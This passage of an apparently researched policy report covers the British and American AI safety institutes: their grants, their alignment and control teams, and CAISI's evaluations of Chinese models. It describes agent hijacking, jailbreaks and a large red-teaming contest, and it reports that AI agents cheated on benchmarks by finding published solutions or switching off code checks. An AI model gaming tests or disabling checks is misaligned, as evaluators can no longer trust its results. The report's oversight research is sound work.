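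UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its Red Team, lists Alignment, Misuse and Control sub-teams. The Alignment sub-team tests models before and after release for deception, sabotage of research and attempts to escape. It also helps companies' safety staff improve how they train and monitor their models. This work is closer to the institute's original testing than to proofs about debate, so the institute now uses "alignment" for two quite different activities.

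A newer team was to study how AI agents could cause harm and what might prevent it. In a job advertisement titled *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, which closed in March 2026, UK AISI said that these risks were much less understood than cyber or biological ones. The team would trace, step by step, how a loss of control might happen, then tell the testing teams which experiments would best show whether it could. It would also work with national security specialists to find remedies suited to a government, such as rules on computing power. Hilton, the head of alignment, was the hiring manager, but the advertisement still named a separate alignment team.

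That team lost its best-known researchers a few months later. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts joined staff from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn, to found Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory and experiments on alignment. More members of the institute's team joined them, though the founders did not say how many stayed. Irving announced a grant of $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving, more than UK AISI's entire annual budget. His departure shows how much the programme had depended on a few people, but it is not in itself evidence that the institute had turned against the work, because he gave family reasons for leaving and remained an adviser.

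### Should a government tester do this work?

Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that it was "a bad take" to think, when he left DeepMind, that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged in AI companies. The companies have far more computing power than the institute and complete access to their own models, and he accepts that some work fits best there, such as training at the largest scale or work that needs full access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks their safety researchers have settled on a narrow range of methods. Some alignment research, such as proofs about debate, also needs little computing power and no access to secret models.

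He is also less confident than many company researchers that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. His example is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022, which avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions. After his team trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and stronger models may generalise better, but nobody can test that on a superhuman model before one exists. This is a reason to study the problem in theory as well.

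These replies support independent research more clearly than government research, and Resolution can now do much of the same work with more money. Government offers other advantages, including access to unreleased models, security specialists and ministers who will act on a finding. The agents team was designed to use these advantages, but a theorist working on debate hardly needs them.

The concern about a conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. An institute that develops a safety method has a reason to judge it favourably, and to judge a company less favourably for choosing another. This is a practical concern with safety cases, because some companies have promised to write them and the institute has helped produce the templates. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an outside criticism of that approach, contrasts it with practice in established safety-critical industries, where engineers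 use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Much of the work on AI is instead meant to justify a system after its developers have built it.

The debate sketch gives little sign of favouritism, since it lists its own weaknesses and states that developers could not yet rely on it. Outsiders can also check a published proof, but not the institute's secret tests. The institute does not license models, so a biased judgement could mislead a company or a minister but could not by itself put an unsafe system on sale.

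Separate teams provide some further protection, but the teams were not fully separate. As chief scientist, Irving worked on debate with the alignment team while advising most of the institute's other research teams. The Red Team's Alignment sub-team also examines models from companies whose training methods it helps to improve. A review by testers who worked on neither the theory nor the advice would be a stronger check.

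## Paying outside researchers: the grant programmes

UK AISI could also change its research by paying people who worked elsewhere. To hire an economist, an institute has to commit to a salary for years and find someone willing to join the civil service, but with a grant it can pay a professor who stays at Yale. Grants also let it support a subject for a year and then drop it without dismissing anyone. Calls for proposals are public, so they show what the institute wants studied even when its own teams work in secret.

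The institute announced three programmes between May 2024 and July 2025. They started with AI's effects on society and ended with alignment and control.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total | £8.5 million | £5 million | Over £15 million at launch, over £27 million by February 2026 |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
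| Who could lead a project | Universities, businesses and other bodies in Britain | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country |
| Subject | How society can withstand AI's risks | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | Alignment and control |

### The systemic safety grants

Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, announced the first programme at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*, the institute partnered with the Alan Turing Institute and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the competition.

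The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defined systemic safety as protecting societies and their infrastructure from the risks of using AI, whereas model safety means making the models themselves safer. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argued that the danger from AI depends on where people use a model as well as on the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made much the same point that month when it criticised the government's reliance on testing.

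The AI Safety Institute had few specialists in systemic AI safety. It hoped applicants would suggest which problems AI was likely to cause over the next two to five years and how to measure them, and it wanted to find groups it had "little awareness of or so far underestimated". Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* invited proposals on topics including misinformation, critical infrastructure and changes in the labour market. A British organisation had to lead each project, but up to 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad.

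More than 300 groups applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82, and the rules let the organisers make part of this cut by lottery. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and the institute made the final choice. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* had reported that the awards would be made in February 2025, but the institute announced the 20 winners on 3 April, seven weeks after it was renamed.

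The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists a varied set of projects. A team at the Alan Turing Institute would study how AI-made disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham would work out how to investigate accidents involving AI, and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre would look at AI in high-hazard workplaces. Researchers in Southampton, London and Queensland would examine models that can identify where someone took a photograph, and ways to protect people from them.

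The institute had already dropped disinformation campaigns from its misuse tests, and the research agenda it published a month after these awards left out privacy. The grants therefore kept some work on both subjects going after the institute's priorities had changed, but not work on bias, which appears in none of the 20 project titles.

Twenty grants of at most £200,000 each cost no more than £4 million, less than half of the programme's £8.5 million. The institute had promised a second phase with larger grants, and finding promising subjects for it was one of the institute's main measures of success for the first phase. By September 2025 the AI Security Institute was describing the programme's objectives in the past tense on its grants page, which did not mention a second phase. The first projects were due to run for 12 months, until about April 2026. The institute did not promise a public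 evaluation when it announced the projects, and it cited no findings from them when it announced its later alignment awards.

### The Challenge Fund

The second programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers presented the fund as part of the institute's "renewed security focus" and said that public confidence in AI would lead more businesses to adopt it.

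Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a notice for researchers seeking funding, lists the fund's subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Of these, only safeguards is mainly about criminals and other attackers. Ian Hogarth called alignment and human oversight two of the main open questions in the field. The first programme had been entirely about societal resilience.

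The institute also ran more of the process itself. Shortlisted applicants worked with one of its researchers, called a research sponsor, to improve their proposals. Project leaders no longer had to be in Britain. However, the institute would normally pay only at the end of a project, once it had approved a final report (AI Security Institute, *AISI Challenge Fund*, 2025). Unlike a large university, a small charity may not be able to pay salaries while it waits.

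Ministers said they would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the institute's timetable allowed 12 weeks for shortlisting, usually four to six weeks to revise the proposal, and another 12 weeks for a decision. An applicant could therefore wait about seven months. Applications closed on 1 August (Contracts Finder, 2025).

The £5 million could pay for 25 grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum. It is unclear how many grants the institute awarded. Its grants page that September listed the number of systemic grants, but no winners and no total. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the institute divided the money among the four subjects, or whether societal resilience received any.

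### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 the institute launched a much larger fund for alignment and control research alone. Ministers said it had over £15 million in backing (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The partners included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders (UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

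Researchers could receive money, computing power or both. Amazon offered up to £5 million in credits for its cloud service, which would allow experiments too expensive for most universities. Private investors could also buy shares in companies working on alignment.

The £15 million was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

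Applicants had to address one of two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, or how to build systems that do not try. The AI Security Institute wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that, within these limits, it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. The fund could also pay specialists from other fields to answer the questions that the institute's alignment team had drawn up for them.

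The institute welcomed people new to alignment and was willing to match independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the grant for them. It recommended projects of six to 24 months, or four to six months if the institute itself was paying, so longer research seems to have depended on the partners' money.

### Who chose the projects

Selection had two stages. Applicants first described the problem in up to 500 words, their planned results in another 500 and their budget in 200. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, required a proposal to be relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and its team to seem capable of carrying it out. The institute's research sponsors did the first review, then spent about a month helping shortlisted applicants write full proposals. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a board made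 the final decision.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most about one in eight applications passed the first stage, while about six in ten shortlisted projects received a grant. Most rejections therefore came at the first stage, when, under the rules, the institute's own researchers judged applications from short summaries alone. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage.

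Outside reviewers had done the first round of selection for the systemic grants. The team judged alignment proposals itself, which was quicker and meant that people who knew the subject well read them, but it also gave the team's own views about promising research more influence. A fund meant to find neglected ideas can miss some of them this way, because a reviewer may find an unfamiliar approach unconvincing when it is described in 500 words.

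The winners were in eight countries, though people had applied from 42. The institute described three of their projects in detail.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it, so the model can separate facts from opinions. A second part proposes hypotheses, and a third checks them. These last two parts communicate in ordinary language, which lets people read their reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.

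Economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They are studying how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They are also studying memory, because a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with staff. Rules that would not work for people might therefore work for AI.

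Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and investigate whether it can steer training towards an aligned model rather than simpler solutions that are not aligned.

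These projects are good examples of what a grant can add to a government laboratory, because none of them would help the institute test next month's model and it would have had difficulty hiring any of the teams. They are also risky, since an elegant theory of incentives or a more predictable optimiser may have little effect on the safety of the models that companies build.

### How much each project received

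In February 2026, as an international AI summit in India ended, ministers announced the 60 awards and new partners including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute. The new partners added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and raised the fund to £27 million. The announcements did not specify how much of the total came from the British government.

£27 million across 60 projects is an average of £450,000 each, more than twice the maximum under either earlier programme. The average would be lower if the total also had to pay for later rounds. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as "now available" and also promised a second round that summer. If the first round had used only the original £15 million, the average would have been £250,000.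 The total may also include cloud credits, which are worth less to a researcher than the same amount in cash.

Later evidence suggests that the first round used most or all of the money. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a page on the fund's website, says that the institute awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in that round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also says that the company's contribution would pay for more projects "in the current round". The average grant was therefore probably close to £450,000, though individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

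### The missing second round

In March 2026 the AI Security Institute still expected to reopen applications in the summer, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By 13 August it had changed the notice on the fund's website to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

It gave no reason in the notice. If the first round had spent the whole £27 million, a second would have needed new money. The second round would also have needed alignment researchers to review hundreds of proposals and advise the winners, and the institute's alignment team lost Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues that year. The change of prime minister and the decision to break up DSIT in July may have made a large new commitment harder. Any of these could explain the decision, and the public record does not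 show which mattered most.

Grants already awarded could continue. Since the institute recommended projects of up to two years, some of the 60 projects may run into 2028. Each team must submit a final report, which the institute will check against the agreed results, but the institute has not promised in the fund's guidance to share the report with anyone outside.

£27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Irving's Resolution more than four times as much in a single grant. The British fund was large by the field's standards in 2025, but a year later government money was much less important to the field.

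### Money from the companies it tests

OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund. Anthropic and Amazon had supported it from the start, and Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI. UK AISI's grants therefore depend partly on companies whose products it is supposed to examine impartially.

A company that helps fund the grants could steer money towards methods it already uses and away from research that might show those methods to be unsafe. Researchers might hesitate to publish a result that could damage the company. The institute might also become less willing to criticise a company whose money it hopes to receive again.

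On the first risk, OpenAI says that its money "does not create a new program or selection process, nor influence the existing process", and only pays for more of the projects that experts had already vetted. Applications had closed five months before OpenAI's contribution became public, which supports this. OpenAI also argues that independent teams should test ideas that do not fit any one company's plans.

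The fund's rules are less reassuring because they allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. This does not show that Anthropic or any other company did so, and separate criteria could have innocent uses, such as letting Canada check that a project met Canadian legal requirements. But a funder that can score proposals and decide which ones to pay for has some influence over the research, even if it never speaks to the common panel.

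The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. It also kept research sponsors off the final panel to stop them from favouring proposals they had helped to write. The rule is sensible, but it deals with bias among the institute's own staff, not pressure from companies.

Publication has weaker protection. The institute said it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money, and advised researchers to check a funder's requirements before releasing results. The earlier systemic grants required researchers to make every reasonable effort to share their findings and release any software under an open-source licence. The newer fund needed such a rule more, because AI companies paid for part of it.

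The advisory board raises a similar issue, because Bengio is a member and his organisation, LawZero, received a grant. Another member works at Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. There is no evidence that Bengio judged LawZero's application, and the conflict rules should have prevented it. But The Alignment Project says its advisers guide its "direction and research focus", and an adviser who helps choose the subjects can benefit an organisation without reading its proposal. Such connections would be hard to avoid entirely in a field with few senior researchers, so the institute could best answer the concern by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

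None of these grant rules covers the risk that the institute will judge a funder's models more leniently. That risk seems modest, because OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a twelfth of UK AISI's annual budget and goes to outside researchers. Losing access to a company's unreleased models would damage the institute's work far more than losing a contribution to a grant fund.

Some critics think the companies gave too little. DIGIT, a technology news site, questioned how seriously OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the British government took the effort, calling £27 million "a rounding error" compared with spending on faster AI development. Larger contributions from the companies would address this criticism but make the fund more dependent on them. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a compulsory levy as a way to pay for regulation. A levy would avoid much of the dependence problem, because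 a company could not threaten to withdraw it.

Outside money may have influenced which subject was funded more than which projects were chosen. Companies and philanthropists were willing to pay for alignment research, and the Alignment Project grew by £12 million in seven months. The systemic grants had only public partners and apparently never reached their second phase. An institute that can nearly double a fund in one field by finding partners has good reason to concentrate its grants there, even if no partner interferes with an application.

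### What the Americans paid for

The American institute appears never to have run an open grant competition of this kind. Under Biden it sought outside help mainly through its consortium, whose members worked under cooperative research agreements. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities under such an agreement, but not money, so a university that wanted to pursue an unusual idea had to find funding elsewhere.

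The US institute's budget of $10 million a year is enough to explain those years. The British Alignment Project alone was worth more than three times as much, and OpenAI's contribution to that project equalled three-quarters of the US institute's annual budget.

NIST paid for outside work on AI through centres run by partners it chose. In 2024 it awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint centre on testing and evaluating AI. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. One was to use AI to make American manufacturing more productive, and the other was to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attack.

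A centre suits an agency that knows what it wants, because one experienced organisation can hire staff, build facilities and work on the same problem for years. An open competition is better for finding people and ideas that officials have not heard of. The American institute was short of money, but NIST still spent $20 million on the MITRE centres, which focus on industry and cyber defence. That sum would have covered more than half of the British alignment fund.

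## The US institute becomes a centre for standards and innovation

In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had given the US AI Safety Institute its tasks, but left the institute in place. The institute then went more than four months without a new public remit. During that time its director left, the press reported that most of its staff might lose their jobs, and NIST rewrote the terms for its research partners. In June the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and listed its duties.

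### Four months without a remit

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left to head the American National Standards Institute, so neither body had a permanent leader when the administration began to cut staff. Axios (2025) reported that the institute's staff had not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris.

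*AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) cited reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year for federal staff. Most of the institute's employees were on probation because the institute was so new.

This threat is weak evidence of what the administration thought about AI safety. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the government's personnel office had suggested on Trump's first day that all agencies consider firing probationary employees, who are much easier to dismiss than other civil servants. A new institute was therefore at risk of losing staff whatever it studied. Lutnick had also praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and told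 senators he wanted the world to adopt American AI standards.

The change to the partners' terms was more clearly about the subject of the research. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED report from March, describes a new agreement for researchers who worked with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It had also removed from the agreement work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. Instead, it asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

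Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit Eleuther, which worked with the institute, told WIRED the changes came more or less directly from the White House. She was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether the White House was involved, or whether the new wording would change what most researchers did. Removing "AI safety" from a list of skills may have changed very little, but deleting the work on synthetic content probably changed more, because it had been a substantial part of the institute's programme in 2024.

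By the time of that report, NIST had lost dozens of employees, far fewer than the 500 in the February reports. It is unclear how many of these employees worked for the institute.

### Lutnick's list of duties

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, made CAISI the government's main contact with industry for testing and joint research. It also set out six specific duties, most of which had counterparts in the institute's work under Biden.

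| Duty in June 2025 | Programme in 2024 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Act as industry's main contact in government | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI; a consortium of about 280 members | Kept |
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidance on misuse, secure software and synthetic content | Kept, but narrower |
| Test models for national security risks under voluntary agreements | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Kept |
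| Compare American and "adversary" AI and track the use of foreign systems | Published tests covered American models only | New |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No equivalent | New |
| Develop tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | TRAINS taskforce | Kept |
| Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards | International network of safety institutes | New aim |
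| Not listed | Labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin | Dropped |
| Not listed | Research on why models produce their outputs | Dropped, partly restored in July |

Lutnick told the centre to concentrate its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its staff had run cyber and biology tests in 2024, so they could continue much of that work. The phrase could still have excluded other subjects. Biden's order had covered the risk that models might escape human control through deception, which a sceptical official could call undemonstrated. But testers can demonstrate deception, as Apollo Research did in its 2023 insider-trading experiment, so the wording left staff some freedom to study it.

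In the same statement Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint reflects many Republicans' suspicion of "AI safety", although the institute had no power to censor or regulate. By renaming the institute, Lutnick could reject the "safety" label while keeping the staff who did the testing.

The duty to resist foreign regulation was the sharpest break, because it gave a scientific body a task in trade diplomacy. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the centre now seemed interested in "capture" instead of collaboration, and that this put the international network of safety institutes in doubt. It conceded that the United States had also used the earlier institute to assert its dominance. The network survived under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST lists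 a set of key evaluation practices that the network's members later published together.

### What the AI Action Plan added

On 23 July 2025 the White House published a plan for American leadership in AI. The plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave CAISI more than a dozen tasks. Some repeated Lutnick's list, including testing American models for cyber and weapons risks and searching foreign ones for backdoors.

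Others were new. The centre was to help other federal agencies evaluate the AI they use, and to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share methods. It was also to work on security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work, on plans for responding to AI failures, and on protecting American developers from hackers and insiders. The White House also wanted it to recruit leading researchers. Its budget was too small for it to do all of this thoroughly.

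The plan also brought back some research that Lutnick had left out. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was to lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (how a model reaches its outputs), control, and resistance to attack. UK AISI studied control to protect against misaligned models, whereas the White House justified the programme by saying that armed forces cannot easily rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can explain. Researchers could do much the same experiments for either purpose.

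Two of the plan's instructions concerned political content. The first was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use or build AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The second was for CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results where appropriate.

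So the institute's work still had political content, but in a different form. NIST had stopped asking its partners to work on fairness and started asking them to reduce ideological bias. The plan also said the government should buy language models only from developers whose systems were objective, and Trump signed an order on "woke AI" the same day. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* welcomed the tests of Chinese models but suggested that declaring that a model reflects objective truth might itself be a social engineering agenda.

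The tests of Chinese models are easier to defend than a test of objectivity would be, because researchers can list the Chinese state's positions on a subject and count how often a model repeats them. People who build products on such a model have good reason to want that information. But a test made up of Chinese narratives cannot detect American ones, even if American models are asked the same questions.

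### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first results on Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It chose DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had attracted worldwide attention in January with its R1 model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the report the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek's models against leading American ones.

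According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 sets of tests, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen sets measured performance.

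NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* repeated many of the scores in December, alongside those of a newer Chinese model. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cyber attack (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
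| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Knowledge in several languages (MMMLU) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

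The best American score is higher than V3.1's in every row, by a wide margin in cyber attack and a small one in general knowledge. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", which is a fair description of the cyber results but not of the rest. V3.1 scored higher than Opus 4 in both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss in six of the eight rows, all except those for cyber attack. gpt-oss was the only open-weight American model in the group, and DeepSeek's models are open-weight too, so a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could reasonably have preferred V3.1 on these figures alone.

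The security results were a better reason to avoid DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

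CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. This result is less useful than the hijacking result, because a criminal who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards altogether and does not need a jailbreak. Hijacking harms ordinary users, who have no reason to tamper with the model.

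To measure censorship, the researchers asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. They did so in both English and Chinese, which suggests that people outside China would also encounter the narratives.

CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost on average 35 per cent less than the best DeepSeek model to reach a similar level of performance. Comparing costs this way is sensible because a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes a great deal before answering. Downloads of DeepSeek models had nevertheless risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

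Critics mainly objected to how the government presented these results. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, argued that NIST had turned open science into a security scare. He noted that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or secret data transfers. Lutnick had told CAISI in June to look for backdoors, so the announcement should have prominently stated the lack of any such finding. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI", which was in the centre's remit before anyone had run a test.

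Hartford's point undermines Lutnick's conclusion that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign developer, a Chinese company, and the flaws it found came from weak security training, which an American model could also have. The point does not undermine CAISI's measurements, because a model that obeys a stranger's instructions can harm its user even if its developer meant well.

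Another difficulty is that CAISI was supposed both to measure the competition between American and Chinese companies and to help the American companies win it. Outsiders could repeat its public tests but not its private ones. The best evidence that CAISI did not simply produce the results its minister wanted is that some later evaluations were favourable to Chinese developers.

### Later evaluations of Chinese models

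In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged the model the most capable yet from China but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi did better than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI also tested for censorship, with a larger set of questions than before. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528, but with only 7 per cent in English.

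The next published evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), appeared in May and put DeepSeek's new model about eight months behind the American leaders. CAISI reached this figure with item response theory, a method from educational testing, using models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability into points so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro had 800 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 999, so Opus had about three times the odds on any given task.

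DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro roughly level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results, and developers could not have seen some of them in advance. But the estimate is an average over five equally weighted fields, and a different choice of fields would have changed it. V4 Pro was about level with the American models in mathematics and well behind the best of them in cyber attack.

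The finding on cost had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, in five of the seven tests that CAISI compared.

In July 2026 the centre assessed another open model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, a month after the administration had reportedly stopped the centre from publishing such work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about equal to an OpenAI model from the previous December. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused requests to build working attacks on software step by step. The centre warned that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards even if the model does well in such tests.

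CAISI reported no results on censorship for either V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. The White House had asked it to publish only "as appropriate", and the centre gave no reason for the omission. By 2026 its published work on Chinese AI was mostly about ability and security. Research on censorship, which looked like the most political part of the Action Plan, had become the least visible.

### Research on agents and measurement

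Much of the centre's technical work had begun before the renaming. In January 2025, while it was still the US AI Safety Institute, its staff published research on how to test agents for hijacking. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a much larger study with UK AISI, several AI companies and Gray Swan, which had organised a public contest. In the contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models.

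The participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others, and the more capable models were not always safer. When the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on a well-defended model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers who want attacks that work widely should therefore develop them against the best-defended models.

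Staff also studied whether agents cheat in tests. NIST described models that searched the internet for published solutions, or switched off the checks that would have shown their code was wrong. Such cheating was rare, occurring in at least 0.3 per cent of Cybench attempts and similar shares in the software test. Three of the Cybench cases came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and one from its o3, and NIST found none among the Chinese models it checked. Four cases are far too few to explain GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek in that test, but a few models that are better at cheating could make a future comparison meaningless.

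In early 2026 the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aimed to help people adopt agents with confidence, make agents act securely on behalf of their users, and let agents from different companies work together. The last aim is traditional work for NIST, like standardising screw threads, and would benefit the industry even if agents posed no danger. The security aim built directly on the research on hijacking.

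NIST also published a report on the statistics of model testing and another on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, test AI before agencies use it. That could give the centre's results more practical influence than they had in 2024, because companies want to sell to the government.

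These projects fit the 2025 remit well, but most of them did not result from it. The technology explains the research better than the change of president does, because companies were selling agents that read email and wrote software, and the British institute was working on the same weaknesses.

### The consortium's new scope

On 29 May 2026, nearly a year after the institute's own name changed, NIST renamed the institute's consortium the NIST AI Consortium. It invited new members and said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

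Six task groups would do the work:

- drafting standards for testing whether an AI system meets its requirements and suits its purpose;
- building tools to assess the risks and effects of AI;
- finding gaps in the science of evaluation;
- studying bias and other limitations of generative AI;
- writing templates for documenting datasets, models and tests;
- sharing methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

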